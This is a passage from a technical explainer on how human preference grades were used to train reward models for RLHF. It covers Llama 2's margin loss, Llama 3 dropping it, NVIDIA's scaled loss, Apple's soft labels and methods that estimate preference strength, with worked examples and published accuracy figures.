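| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 | 88 |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 | 46 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371 | 35 |
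| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237 | 189 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440 | 240 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338 | 139 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123 | 110 |
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

Only Stack Exchange comes close to Meta's collection in size, and its preferences come from votes on a public forum. The four OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, for which annotators compared answers directly, total about 356,000 comparisons, a quarter of Meta's number. Among the public datasets, only Anthropic's two contain conversations with several turns. Their answers average 88 tokens in the helpfulness data and 46 in the red-teaming data, compared with 234 in Meta's.

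The longer texts give a reward model more context to learn from, but annotators also have more to compare. One answer may be more accurate and the other better organised, and annotators have to account for both differences in a single grade.

### Why each round needed new answers

A reward model learns from answers written by particular versions of a chatbot, and tuning then changes how the chatbot writes. Suppose an early version often gets the storage time for cooked rice wrong. From comparisons of its answers, the reward model learns to score three or four days above three weeks. Once tuning has removed that mistake, the reward model must score two correct answers that differ in clarity or detail, and the early comparisons contain little evidence about those differences.

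Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't been trained on the newest kind of answer. Before each new round of tuning, they collected comparisons of answers from the latest Llama 2-Chat. These comparisons improved the reward model, which helped train a better chatbot, and that chatbot generated answers for later batches. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF in this way. Anthropic had run a similar cycle for about five weeks in its online phase.

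After each update, Meta had both the new model and the previous one write answers for the next round of annotation. This made the answers more varied and let Meta check, with no extra work, whether the new model had become worse. But it makes the grades harder to interpret, because when the two answers in a pair come from different versions, the grade depends partly on how much those versions differ.

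Developers generally assume that comparisons should use answers from the model they are training or a close relative, but Lambert notes that the need for this "is not well documented". Touvron and colleagues don't report an experiment that compares new comparisons with an equal number of old ones. They kept the public datasets, whose answers came from other models or people, in the training mixture and saw no harm from it. Older data may therefore be worth keeping, even if it can't replace new data.

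Companies that sell annotation also usually deliver data weekly. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks. The first weeks are spent settling the instructions, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early data. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Meta had much longer to adjust over its 14 batches.

### Harder prompts over time

As well as changing the models, Meta asked annotators to write relatively simple prompts at first, then more complex ones that would teach Llama 2-Chat new skills.

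To show that the prompts got harder, the team sampled answers to the prompts in each helpfulness batch and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and median scores fell over successive batches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't strictly comparable between prompts.

In another of Meta's checks, three annotators used a 1-to-7 scale to rate individual answers to a separate set of prompts. The average reward score rose with the rating, so the scores were somewhat comparable across prompts in practice, although the training method didn't guarantee it.

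### Fewer strong preferences

As the project went on, the share of comparisons graded "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues show this in a chart without exact percentages. They attribute the shift to the improvement of Llama 2-Chat, which left annotators choosing between two answers of equally high quality.

This is plausible, especially since tuning removed the worst answers first. In an early pair, one answer might give sound advice about storing cooked rice and the other dangerous advice, so an annotator would choose the top preference grade. In a later pair, both answers might correctly say how many days the rice keeps, with one adding a useful tip about cooling it quickly.

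Other changes could have had the same effect. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter commentary published when the models came out, links the shrinking preferences to the model converging. Two versions that write similarly will produce near-ties even if both answers are mediocre. Harder prompts and longer answers may also have left more annotators unsure, and the bottom grade covers both unsure judgments and true near-ties. New annotators also kept joining, and they may have used the scale differently from the first group. The published chart isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

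The share of strong preferences is a poor measure of data quality, because a batch with many "negligibly better" ratings may come from careless annotators or from careful ones comparing pairs of excellent answers.

Pooling the batches creates another problem, because strong grades will come disproportionately from early models and simple prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators marked 30% of comparisons "significantly better" in the first seven batches and 10% in the last seven. The early batches would hold 20% of all comparisons but 43% of the strongest grades. Giving those grades extra weight in training would then also give extra weight to mistakes that the newest chatbot may no longer make.

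The meaning of a grade may also have changed during collection. Annotators who spend weeks reading good answers may start to call a small flaw "significant", or they may reserve the word for blunders they now rarely see. Touvron and colleagues do not report asking later annotators to regrade some of the early pairs, which would have shown whether standards had shifted.

### What Meta did not publish

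Meta released the weights of Llama 2-Chat but not the comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what six model families disclose about their training, found no public preference data from any Llama model. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Interconnects reported no sign that Meta would release the reward models.

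The cost is also unknown. Interconnects published two different estimates based on market rates, one of over $8 million and one of about $25 million. Across 1.4 million comparisons, that is about $6 to $18 each.

Chalkidis points out that Meta disclosed neither the number of annotators nor their demographics. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least partly disclosed both for their own annotators. Readers therefore can't tell whether a few prolific annotators set the standard for "significantly better" in Llama 2's data, as could have happened in Anthropic's early data.

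Meta does describe how it selected annotators. Candidates took four tests:

- A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing.
- A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
- A third test had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.
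- In the last test, candidates wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta assessed by hand.

Chalkidis thinks these tests applied to the people who wrote example answers, and considers it unknown whether the people who compared answers also took them. The ranking questions suggest that at least some did, and Meta says the tests were used to select people for its "different data collection tasks". The later quality review is less likely to have covered comparisons. Reviewers checked grammar, spelling and consistency with the conversation, and could edit an answer before approving it. These steps make sense for written examples but not for a choice between two model outputs.

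Touvron and colleagues state that annotators agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different, but they give no agreement figures for the 1.4 million comparisons. The closest figures come from their evaluation of the finished chatbot against its rivals, in which three annotators judged each pair on a seven-point scale. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance as weighted kappa does, and was lower when the two chatbots were closely matched. Meta describes using three annotators per pair only for its evaluations, although Interconnects assumed that three people had also judged each training pair.

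## How Llama 2 used preference strength, and what more data added (2023)

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might not perform well on both. Each started from a version of the chatbot, so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the chatbot and be less likely to give high scores to invented facts. For helpfulness, Meta built the annotators' grades of preference strength into the training loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

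### The margin loss

Meta's margin loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one change. It subtracts a fixed amount m, the margin, from the reward gap before turning the gap into a probability:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − m)))]

The margin depends only on the grade. Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones. The table also shows how strongly each margin pushes apart the scores of a pair whose gap is currently 1.0.

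| Grade | Small margin | Pull at a gap of 1.0 | Large margin | Pull at a gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

In the earlier example, the sound advice about storing rice scored 1.0 higher than the dangerous advice, which gave a loss of 0.31 and a pull of 0.27. The annotator marked the sound advice "significantly better", so the large margin is 3. Subtracting it from the lead of 1.0 gives −2.0, which raises the loss to 2.13 and the pull to 0.88. With this margin, the sound advice has to lead by 3 points to get the same loss as a tie would without it. A lead of only 1 gives the same loss as if the model had given the right answer a 12% chance of winning.

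The misspelling pair, marked "slightly better", gets a margin of 1. At the same gap of 1.0, its pull is 0.50, so training now pushes harder on the dangerous rice advice than on the misspelling. The two pulls are equal only when the rice pair's gap is 2 points wider than the misspelling pair's.

The margin also amplifies mistakes. If an annotator clicks "significantly better" for the wrong rice answer, the recorded gap is −1.0, and the margin raises the loss for that record from 1.31 to 4.02. When Llama 2 came out, Interconnects called the margin a logical step, as long as the annotators' scores weren't too noisy.

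Meta chose the margins by hand. The large set of margins spaces neighbouring grades equally, although the annotators' instructions don't define those distances. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers aren't based on any model of how people assign grades. Where annotators rate each answer separately, Lambert suggests using the difference between the two ratings as the margin, so that ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. This avoids choosing the margins by hand but still assumes that the rating scale is evenly spaced.

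Many of the public comparisons in Meta's training data lacked its four grades of preference strength. Stack Exchange voters, for example, can't mark an answer "significantly better". Meta doesn't explain what margin it gave these pairs. If it was zero, the margin affected only part of the training data.

### A gain of half a point

To measure the effect, Meta trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin, with the small margins and with the large ones. The table gives each version's percentage accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

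| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin raised overall accuracy by about half a point. Its largest effect was on "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%. On near-ties, large margins did slightly worse than no margin and 0.7 points worse than small margins. One reason may be that near-ties have a margin of zero, so larger margins increase the influence of every other pair on training and reduce the relative influence of near-ties.

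Meta published no error bars. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch, so the test set contained at most about 14,000. If two reward models disagree about the winner in a tenth of those pairs, chance will often produce a difference of up to half a percentage point in accuracy. Two training runs with identical settings can also differ, and Meta doesn't report repeating any runs. The overall gain is therefore borderline. The improvement on clear pairs is more convincing because it is larger and accuracy rose at each step from no margin to small to large.

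The margin's gain of half a point is modest, but it took little extra work, because an annotator who has already read both answers needs only a moment to grade the choice. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier measurements, doubling the number of comparisons added roughly one to two points. At that rate, getting the same half point from more data would take perhaps 20% to 40% more comparisons.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) later tested a margin that varied continuously with a calculated measure of preference strength, which replaced the annotators' grades. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the margin alone also brought only minor improvements, which the paper attributes to the differences in these pairs already being large. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better. Applying the margin to all the data did improve the reward model.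 Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3.

### Scores in two clusters

As a side effect, reward models trained with the margin gave more extreme scores. Their scores on the test set formed two clusters, one high and one low, and the large margins made this split more pronounced.

Adding a margin to the loss spreads the scores out. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer the sound rice advice, and everyone, including the dissenters, marks their choice "significantly better". Under the ordinary loss, the best-fitting score gap is 2.9, which corresponds to a 95% chance of preference. With a margin of 3, the best-fitting gap is 5.9. Read as a Bradley–Terry prediction, that gap means a 99.7% chance, which is higher than the share of annotators who preferred the advice. The gap now reflects both how often people prefer an answer and how strongly they say they prefer it.

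This is a reasonable goal, since frequency alone can't separate dangerous advice from a misspelling. But anyone using the scores needs to know that the scale has changed. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the usual choice for RLHF) can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and they suggested more work on calibrating the scores.

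How much this mattered for Llama 2-Chat depends on how Meta used the scores. Up to the fourth of its five RLHF versions, Meta relied on rejection sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. This uses only the order of the scores, so stretching them doesn't change which answer is picked. Meta added PPO only after that, and PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores.

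Before PPO, Meta "whitened" the scores, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also recommends keeping rewards within a stable range so that PPO doesn't become unstable. Whitening would undo a uniform stretch of the scale, but it can't merge two clusters of scores. If a batch contains four answers scoring 4.4, 4.0, −4.0 and −4.4, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the difference between the two good answers from 0.4 to about 0.1. The chatbot would mainly learn to avoid answers in the lower cluster, and would learn much less about which of the good answers is better.

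Part of the split may be an effect of the scale. Meta often passes its reward scores through the logistic function, which converts them to numbers between 0 and 1 and squeezes high scores together near 1 and low scores near 0. A single bell curve centred on zero turns into two humps on this scale once its standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. If the scale caused the whole split, converting the scores back and whitening them, as Meta did, would have removed the problem.

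Wider gaps between scores could even help training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a policy is likely to write. The minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that time. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model could produce a better chatbot than a more accurate one with lower variance. The team rescaled rewards before comparing them, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't count as an improvement.

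By this reasoning, two clusters of scores would help while the chatbot still writes answers that fall into both, because the scores separate those answers sharply. Once nearly all its answers fall into the upper cluster, the variance of the scores could drop and progress could slow. Accuracy doesn't measure either effect because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. To test for these effects, Meta would have needed to tune two chatbots, one against each kind of reward model, and it reports no such experiment.

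### Accuracy by grade

The accuracy of the final reward models depends on preference strength. The figures are percentages, and each model is tested on its own kind of data.

| Grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 64.5 |

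The helpfulness model did little better than guessing on near-ties. It probably couldn't have done much better, because an annotator who clicks "negligibly better / unsure" may well choose the other answer on another day. The model was still wrong on about a fifth of the "significantly better" pairs. Some of those errors will be annotators' mistakes, but a reward model with that error rate will still often reward the chatbot for the worse answer.

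The safety model was more accurate at every grade, by nearly 14 points for "significantly better" pairs, yet its overall accuracy was only 1.3 points higher. The mix of grades explains the small overall gap. The published averages imply that "significantly better" pairs made up at most about a quarter of the safety test set and about a third of the helpfulness test set. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties a test set contains, and readers can't compare figures from different datasets without knowing the mix of grades in each.

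Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the response people preferred in 63.2% of Meta's own comparisons and 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Part of the difference is probably because Anthropic had removed the comparisons with its weakest preference grade. Meta's comparisons were also hard for GPT-4, which scored 58.6% when prompted to choose the better answer.

Meta also added a term to the loss that trained the safety reward model to predict which answers were labeled safe. This raised overall accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%, about as much as the margin did. The share of unsafe answers that the model caught with a fixed cutoff on the score rose more, from 73.0% to 90.4%. A safety label applies to one answer, so it helps set the zero point of the score, which comparisons leave undetermined. A grade of preference strength can't do this because it describes only the difference between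 two answers.

### Do clear pairs matter most?

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving Llama 2-Chat. If they are right, the margin was worth adding, because it improved accuracy most on those pairs and reduced it little elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, since confusing sound rice advice with dangerous advice does real harm, while confusing two nearly equal answers does almost none, at least on that one prompt. Annotators also agree more often on clear pairs, so those labels are more reliable. But Meta reports no experiment that improved accuracy on clear pairs alone and then measured the effect on the chatbot.

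More recent work suggests the opposite. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how a reward model's mistakes on different kinds of answer affect the tuned policy. They assumed that tuning reaches the best policy for a given reward model and penalty, and that answer quality is spread evenly from worst to best. The ideal policy weights answers exponentially by score, so mistakes about the best answers dominate the result. A reward model that reverses the order of the best answers can look acceptable at first, but quality collapses as tuning moves the policy further from its starting point. A reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result after moderate tuning.

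The team then tested the idea on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model checks, instead of a Bradley–Terry reward model. When they refined a rubric by comparing two answers from a strong model, the tuned chatbot beat a fixed comparison model on 36.8% of general prompts, compared with 33.5% when the two answers came from a weaker model. The figures were 26.5% and 22.4% on health questions, and nearly equal on a second set of general prompts, at 33.1% and 32.8%.

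These results don't directly contradict Meta's claim, because a clear pair doesn't necessarily contain a bad answer. An excellent answer may be significantly better than a good one. The two findings may also apply to different stages of tuning. An early chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice needs a reward model that can detect it. Once such answers are rare, the chatbot's remaining choices are between good answers, and Meta's annotators increasingly marked those pairs as near-ties. Margins that reduce accuracy on near-ties would then cause harm late in tuning, when it is hardest to notice.

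### A curve that kept rising

Each week, Meta retrained reward models of several sizes on all the comparisons collected so far. Accuracy generally rose with more data, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on similar amounts. Accuracy had not levelled off after 14 batches, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more annotation would improve it further. Repeating the existing comparisons could not replace collecting new ones, because training for more than one pass could make the reward models overfit.

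Returns from more data can fall sharply even when accuracy has not levelled off. In the earlier studies, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data. A curve like that never becomes flat, but each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. Meta's second batch quadrupled the total number of comparisons, while the fourteenth, though 15 times larger than the second, increased it by only 21%. At one to two points per doubling, the fourteenth batch would add roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. Going by the cost estimates from Interconnects, it would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.4 million. The margin brought a similar gain and required only an extra click on each comparison.

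Meta didn't publish a formula for its curve, so its slope can't be compared precisely with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Touvron and colleagues expected that, other things being equal, any gain in reward model accuracy would also improve the chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test of reward models, later found that accuracy only roughly predicts the results of PPO.

### More data, or newer data?

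Meta's rising curve doesn't isolate the value of additional comparisons, because the comparisons changed as their number grew. Later batches contained longer answers to harder prompts. Newer versions of Llama 2-Chat wrote those answers, and annotators with more practice judged them. A reward model trained on all 14 batches therefore had both more data and more relevant data than one trained on three.

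Meta's test set pooled held-out comparisons from every batch, including the last. If Meta used the same pool for the curve, the reward model trained on the first three batches was tested partly on answers from chatbots that didn't exist when annotators labelled its training data. Some of the later improvement would then come from training on answers more like those in the test set, and would appear even if the total number of comparisons had stayed the same.

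There is good evidence that the age of the data matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that a fixed preference model became less accurate as the policy being trained against it gave answers further from the preference model's training data.

Before Llama 2 appeared, Bai and colleagues had separated the effect of newer comparisons from the effect of having more of them. They trained one set of reward models on about 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic's first batch, and another set on the same total number, split evenly between that batch, the rejection-sampling batch and the online batch. They then tuned a 52-billion-parameter chatbot against each set, with identical settings. Workers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the mixture, so newer comparisons were more useful than an equal number of old ones.

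That experiment doesn't show how much of Meta's curve was due to newer data. It compared chatbots, whereas Meta's curve measured reward model accuracy. The mixture was also more varied than the first batch alone, and variety might have helped even without newer answers. Newer comparisons can also lower measured accuracy, because better answers are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model for helpfulness, trained on all three batches, reached 74% on test comparisons from the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the online one.

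Meta could have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data using the comparisons it already had. Training on random samples of increasing size, each drawn from all 14 batches, would have shown the effect of amount alone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) later ran a similar test, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 with the same labeller throughout. Training on equal numbers of comparisons from different weeks would have shown the effect of newer data. The results would matter to a developer deciding what data to buy. If most of the rise came from newer answers, another quarter of a million comparisons of an old chatbot's answers would add less than expected from Meta's curve, and a much smaller batch of comparisons of the current chatbot's answers might add more.

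## Llama 3 drops the margin and other ways of using strength are tried (2024)

Meta described Llama 3 in July 2024, a year after Llama 2. Annotators still graded every preference, but according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta now used the grades only to decide which comparisons to keep, and then trained on all of those with equal weight. NVIDIA and Apple used the grades in the loss, NVIDIA by turning them into weights and Apple by turning them into probabilities.

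### Four grades collected, two kept

For Llama 3, Meta collected comparisons at each turn of a conversation, much as it had for Llama 2. The two answers came from different models, which might differ in training data or methods. The four grades were nearly the same, but the lowest was now "marginally better" and no longer covered "unsure".

Conversations averaged 3.8 turns, almost the same as for Llama 2, while the average answer grew from 234 tokens to 284. General English made up 82% of the comparisons and averaged 4.1 turns, while conversations about reasoning and tool use averaged 1.6. Meta's statistics give each category's share of the comparisons but not how many there were.

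For training, Meta kept only the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". It would keep the rice pair with the dangerous advice and discard the misspelling pair, which was marked "slightly better". This cutoff is stricter than Anthropic's, which removed only the weakest grade. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that deleting hesitant labels made a reward model worse, although OpenAI started with far fewer comparisons.

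Meta doesn't report how many comparisons it discarded, but the share was probably large, since near-ties had become more common as Llama 2-Chat improved. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that discarding comparisons wastes annotators' work and that merging the top two grades also loses information.

### Edited answers as a third rank

For some prompts, annotators improved the answer they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Meta then ranked the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

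An annotator might pick the sound rice advice and add that leftovers should go into the fridge within an hour. The ranking then contains three pairs, and because reward gaps add up, the edited answer must outscore the dangerous one by more than the original does. But the ranking doesn't show whether the edit fixed a serious omission or made a trivial change. Meta doesn't describe grading the edits, so a tiny improvement may have counted as much as a large one, even though Meta discarded pairs that annotators had marked "slightly better". Anthropic's rewritten answers had a similar weakness.

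### The evidence against the margin

For Llama 3, Meta kept the Llama 2 loss but removed the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Meta had published the half-point gain for Llama 2, but this time it published no figures comparing accuracy with and without the margin, and didn't say at what dataset size the benefit faded. Lambert repeats Meta's reason without further measurements, and adds that no way of training on preference strength has become standard.

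Meta's explanation is plausible. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn from the choices alone that people prefer some kinds of answer more reliably than others, which leaves less for the margin to add.

The filter could also explain the result. After Meta removed the two weakest grades, Llama 2's margins for the other two differed by only a third of a point in the small set of margins and one point in the large set. If Meta tested the margin on filtered data, it should have expected little benefit at any dataset size.

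Llama 3's training also made less use of the size of reward gaps. In rejection sampling, the reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, which depends only on the order of the scores. Meta then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons and needs no reward model. Meta also tried PPO, which uses the size of the gaps, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better.

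So Meta's decision is weak evidence about margins in general. It also doesn't show that preference strength is useless, because Meta still used the grades to choose its training data.

### Grades as weights

NVIDIA's scaled loss uses the grade as a multiplier. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced it as a variant of Meta's margin loss, with the number m moved outside the logarithm:

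loss = −m ln P

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", NVIDIA's top grade. With a reward gap of 1.0, the rice pair had an ordinary loss of 0.31 and a pull of 0.27. A weight of 3 raises the loss to 0.94 and the pull to 0.81. The misspelling pair has a weight of 1, so its loss and pull stay the same. Weighting the rice pair by 3 is similar to including it three times in the training data.

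The scaled loss therefore treats a grade as a number of votes. Suppose 73 annotators mark answer A "slightly better" and 27 mark answer B "much better". If each "much better" counts three times, A has 73 votes and B has 81, so the best-fitting reward model scores B 0.1 points higher. With the ordinary loss, it would score A 1.0 points higher. Whether B should win depends on whether one "much better" really is worth three "slightly betters", and the annotators were not asked about that.

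If everyone gives the same grade, the weights cancel out. When 95% of annotators prefer the sound rice advice and all of them, including the dissenters, use the top grade, the best-fitting gap is 2.9, the same as without weights. The margin loss would make it 5.9. If nobody disagrees about either rice pair, a weight makes the gap widen faster but doesn't set a limit on it.

### Grades as probabilities

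Apple used soft labels, which OpenAI had used only for ties in WebGPT. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the report on the models behind Apple's writing and assistant features, gives each grade a target probability. Training on a soft label stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once the reward model's prediction reaches the target.

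| Grade | Target probability | Gap at which the pull vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

At a gap of 1.0, the rice pair has a loss of 0.36 and a pull of 0.22, and training widens the gap until it reaches 2.94. The misspelling pair has a pull of only 0.02 at the same gap because it has almost reached its target. Unlike weights, soft labels give the two pairs different final gaps even if annotators are unanimous about both.

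Taken literally, the target for each grade is the chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. But in the misspelling pair, far more than 75% of people would choose the correct spelling. Apple's reward model still learns to predict 75%, because the annotator called the difference slight. Its predictions therefore mix how many people prefer an answer with how much they prefer it.

Soft labels also narrow the gap when annotators disagree. If 95% of them mark the sound rice advice "significantly better" and the other 5% say the same of the dangerous advice, the disagreement alone lowers the prediction to 95%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9. Soft labels lower the average target further, to 0.905, which reduces the best-fitting gap to 2.3.

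Gunter and colleagues report that soft labels worked better than Meta's margin loss. They also had annotators rate each answer separately for following instructions, length, truthfulness and harmlessness, and trained the reward model to predict these ratings as a side task. They report that this improved accuracy, but give no figures for either result. A similar side task had brought no significant gain for WebGPT. Apple kept the separate ratings for its next models, according to its 2025 report, also called *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*.

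### How the losses treat a mistake

The next table shows each loss's pull on the rice pair when the pair has the top grade. A negative gap means the reward model scores the dangerous advice higher, and a negative pull narrows the gap.

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Target of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
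| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect. The weight pushes the reward model much harder when it is badly wrong, while the margin keeps pushing after the model is clearly right. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin's high loss on correct predictions could push a model away from them. This can't happen for the pair itself, because the margin still widens the gap in the right direction. The harm would be to other pairs, which have less influence on training as a result.

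Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be less affected by annotators' errors, because people make more mistakes about slight differences and those comparisons get the least weight. But a mistaken top grade produces a larger loss than it would with the margin. If an annotator clicks "much better" for the dangerous advice when the reward model favours the sound advice by 3 points, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The soft label is affected least, with a loss of 2.90.

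### NVIDIA's matched test

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 graded pairs, each judged by several annotators. All the models started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. The team tested them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 answer pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall RewardBench score is the average of the four category scores.

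In a second set of runs, the team started with a model it had already trained to predict ratings of single answers. That model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons.

| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Ratings model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first both times and was the only one that improved on the ratings model. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons are about as useful as separate ratings, as long as training takes preference strength into account.

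The margin made little difference overall, but compared with the ordinary loss, it raised the safety score by 4.1 points and lowered reasoning by 3.1 and harder chat by 1.8. The scaled loss raised harder chat by 3.2 points and safety by 2.7, and lowered reasoning by 1.9. Changes this large within categories suggest that much of the overall differences could be due to chance.

The training runs were also very short, with each model seeing the data once in batches of 128 pairs, or about 53 updates. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions from each run, and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Every figure in the table is the best of about twelve attempts on the test itself, and the team published no error bars or repeated runs. Retraining without the few prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the top score from 93.7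 to 93.3. Differences of less than half a point probably mean little. The scaled loss's lead of 1.2 points over the other two is more convincing, particularly as it also came first from the other starting point, but one small dataset can't establish how large the benefit is.

How NVIDIA collected the grades seems to have mattered too. Wang and colleagues repeated the scaled-loss run using the difference between two separate ratings as the strength, much as Lambert suggests for the margin. This model scored 92.9, slightly below the ratings model it started from. The run that used direct comparisons scored 93.7.

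They also adapted all three losses for DPO and tuned chatbots with them. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with GPT-4 as the judge, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weights. The uncertainty was about 3 points either way, so any advantage from the margin or the weights was too small to detect.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a later reward model, INF-ORM, that used the same idea with grades from an AI. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 80,000 comparisons, weighted according to GPT-4o's judgement of how much better each chosen answer was, and it scored 95.0 on RewardBench. This shows that weighting can work with far more data than NVIDIA used, but not how much the weights contributed, because there was no unweighted version for comparison.

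### Estimating strength with models

Many public datasets have no grades, so researchers also tried to estimate preference strength afterwards. For *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), Qin, Feng and Yang had GPT-4 grade part of Anthropic's dataset on a four-point scale like Llama 2's. Training with these grades as margins raised accuracy on Anthropic's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%, about the same gain Meta had found with human grades.

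Qin and colleagues then proposed a margin that needs no grades. Pairs with a reward gap below the average for their training batch get that average as their margin, and pairs above it get none. Suppose the average is 1.0, the misspelling pair has a gap of 0.2 and the dangerous-advice pair has a gap of 1.2. The method raises the pull on the misspelling pair from 0.45 to 0.69 and leaves the pull on the dangerous-advice pair at 0.23. This may help a reward model separate pairs that are difficult for it, but the method can't distinguish those from pairs where the difference hardly matters.

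*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes a more elaborate way to estimate preference strength. The team, mostly from Fudan University, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, shuffling the order for each one, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores across the ten. The average gap was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen answer refused and the rejected one gave an address. It was 0.003 for a request about a running routine, where both answers only asked what kind the user wanted.

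For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on that label. To check whether such labels were wrong, the team had GPT-4 judge held-out pairs. GPT-4's choice matched the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

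The team then split the training data into ten equal parts by estimated strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about the same as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two parts made them useful for training. The strongest tenth wasn't the best part to train on alone, apparently because the reward model picked up superficial patterns that made those pairs easy.

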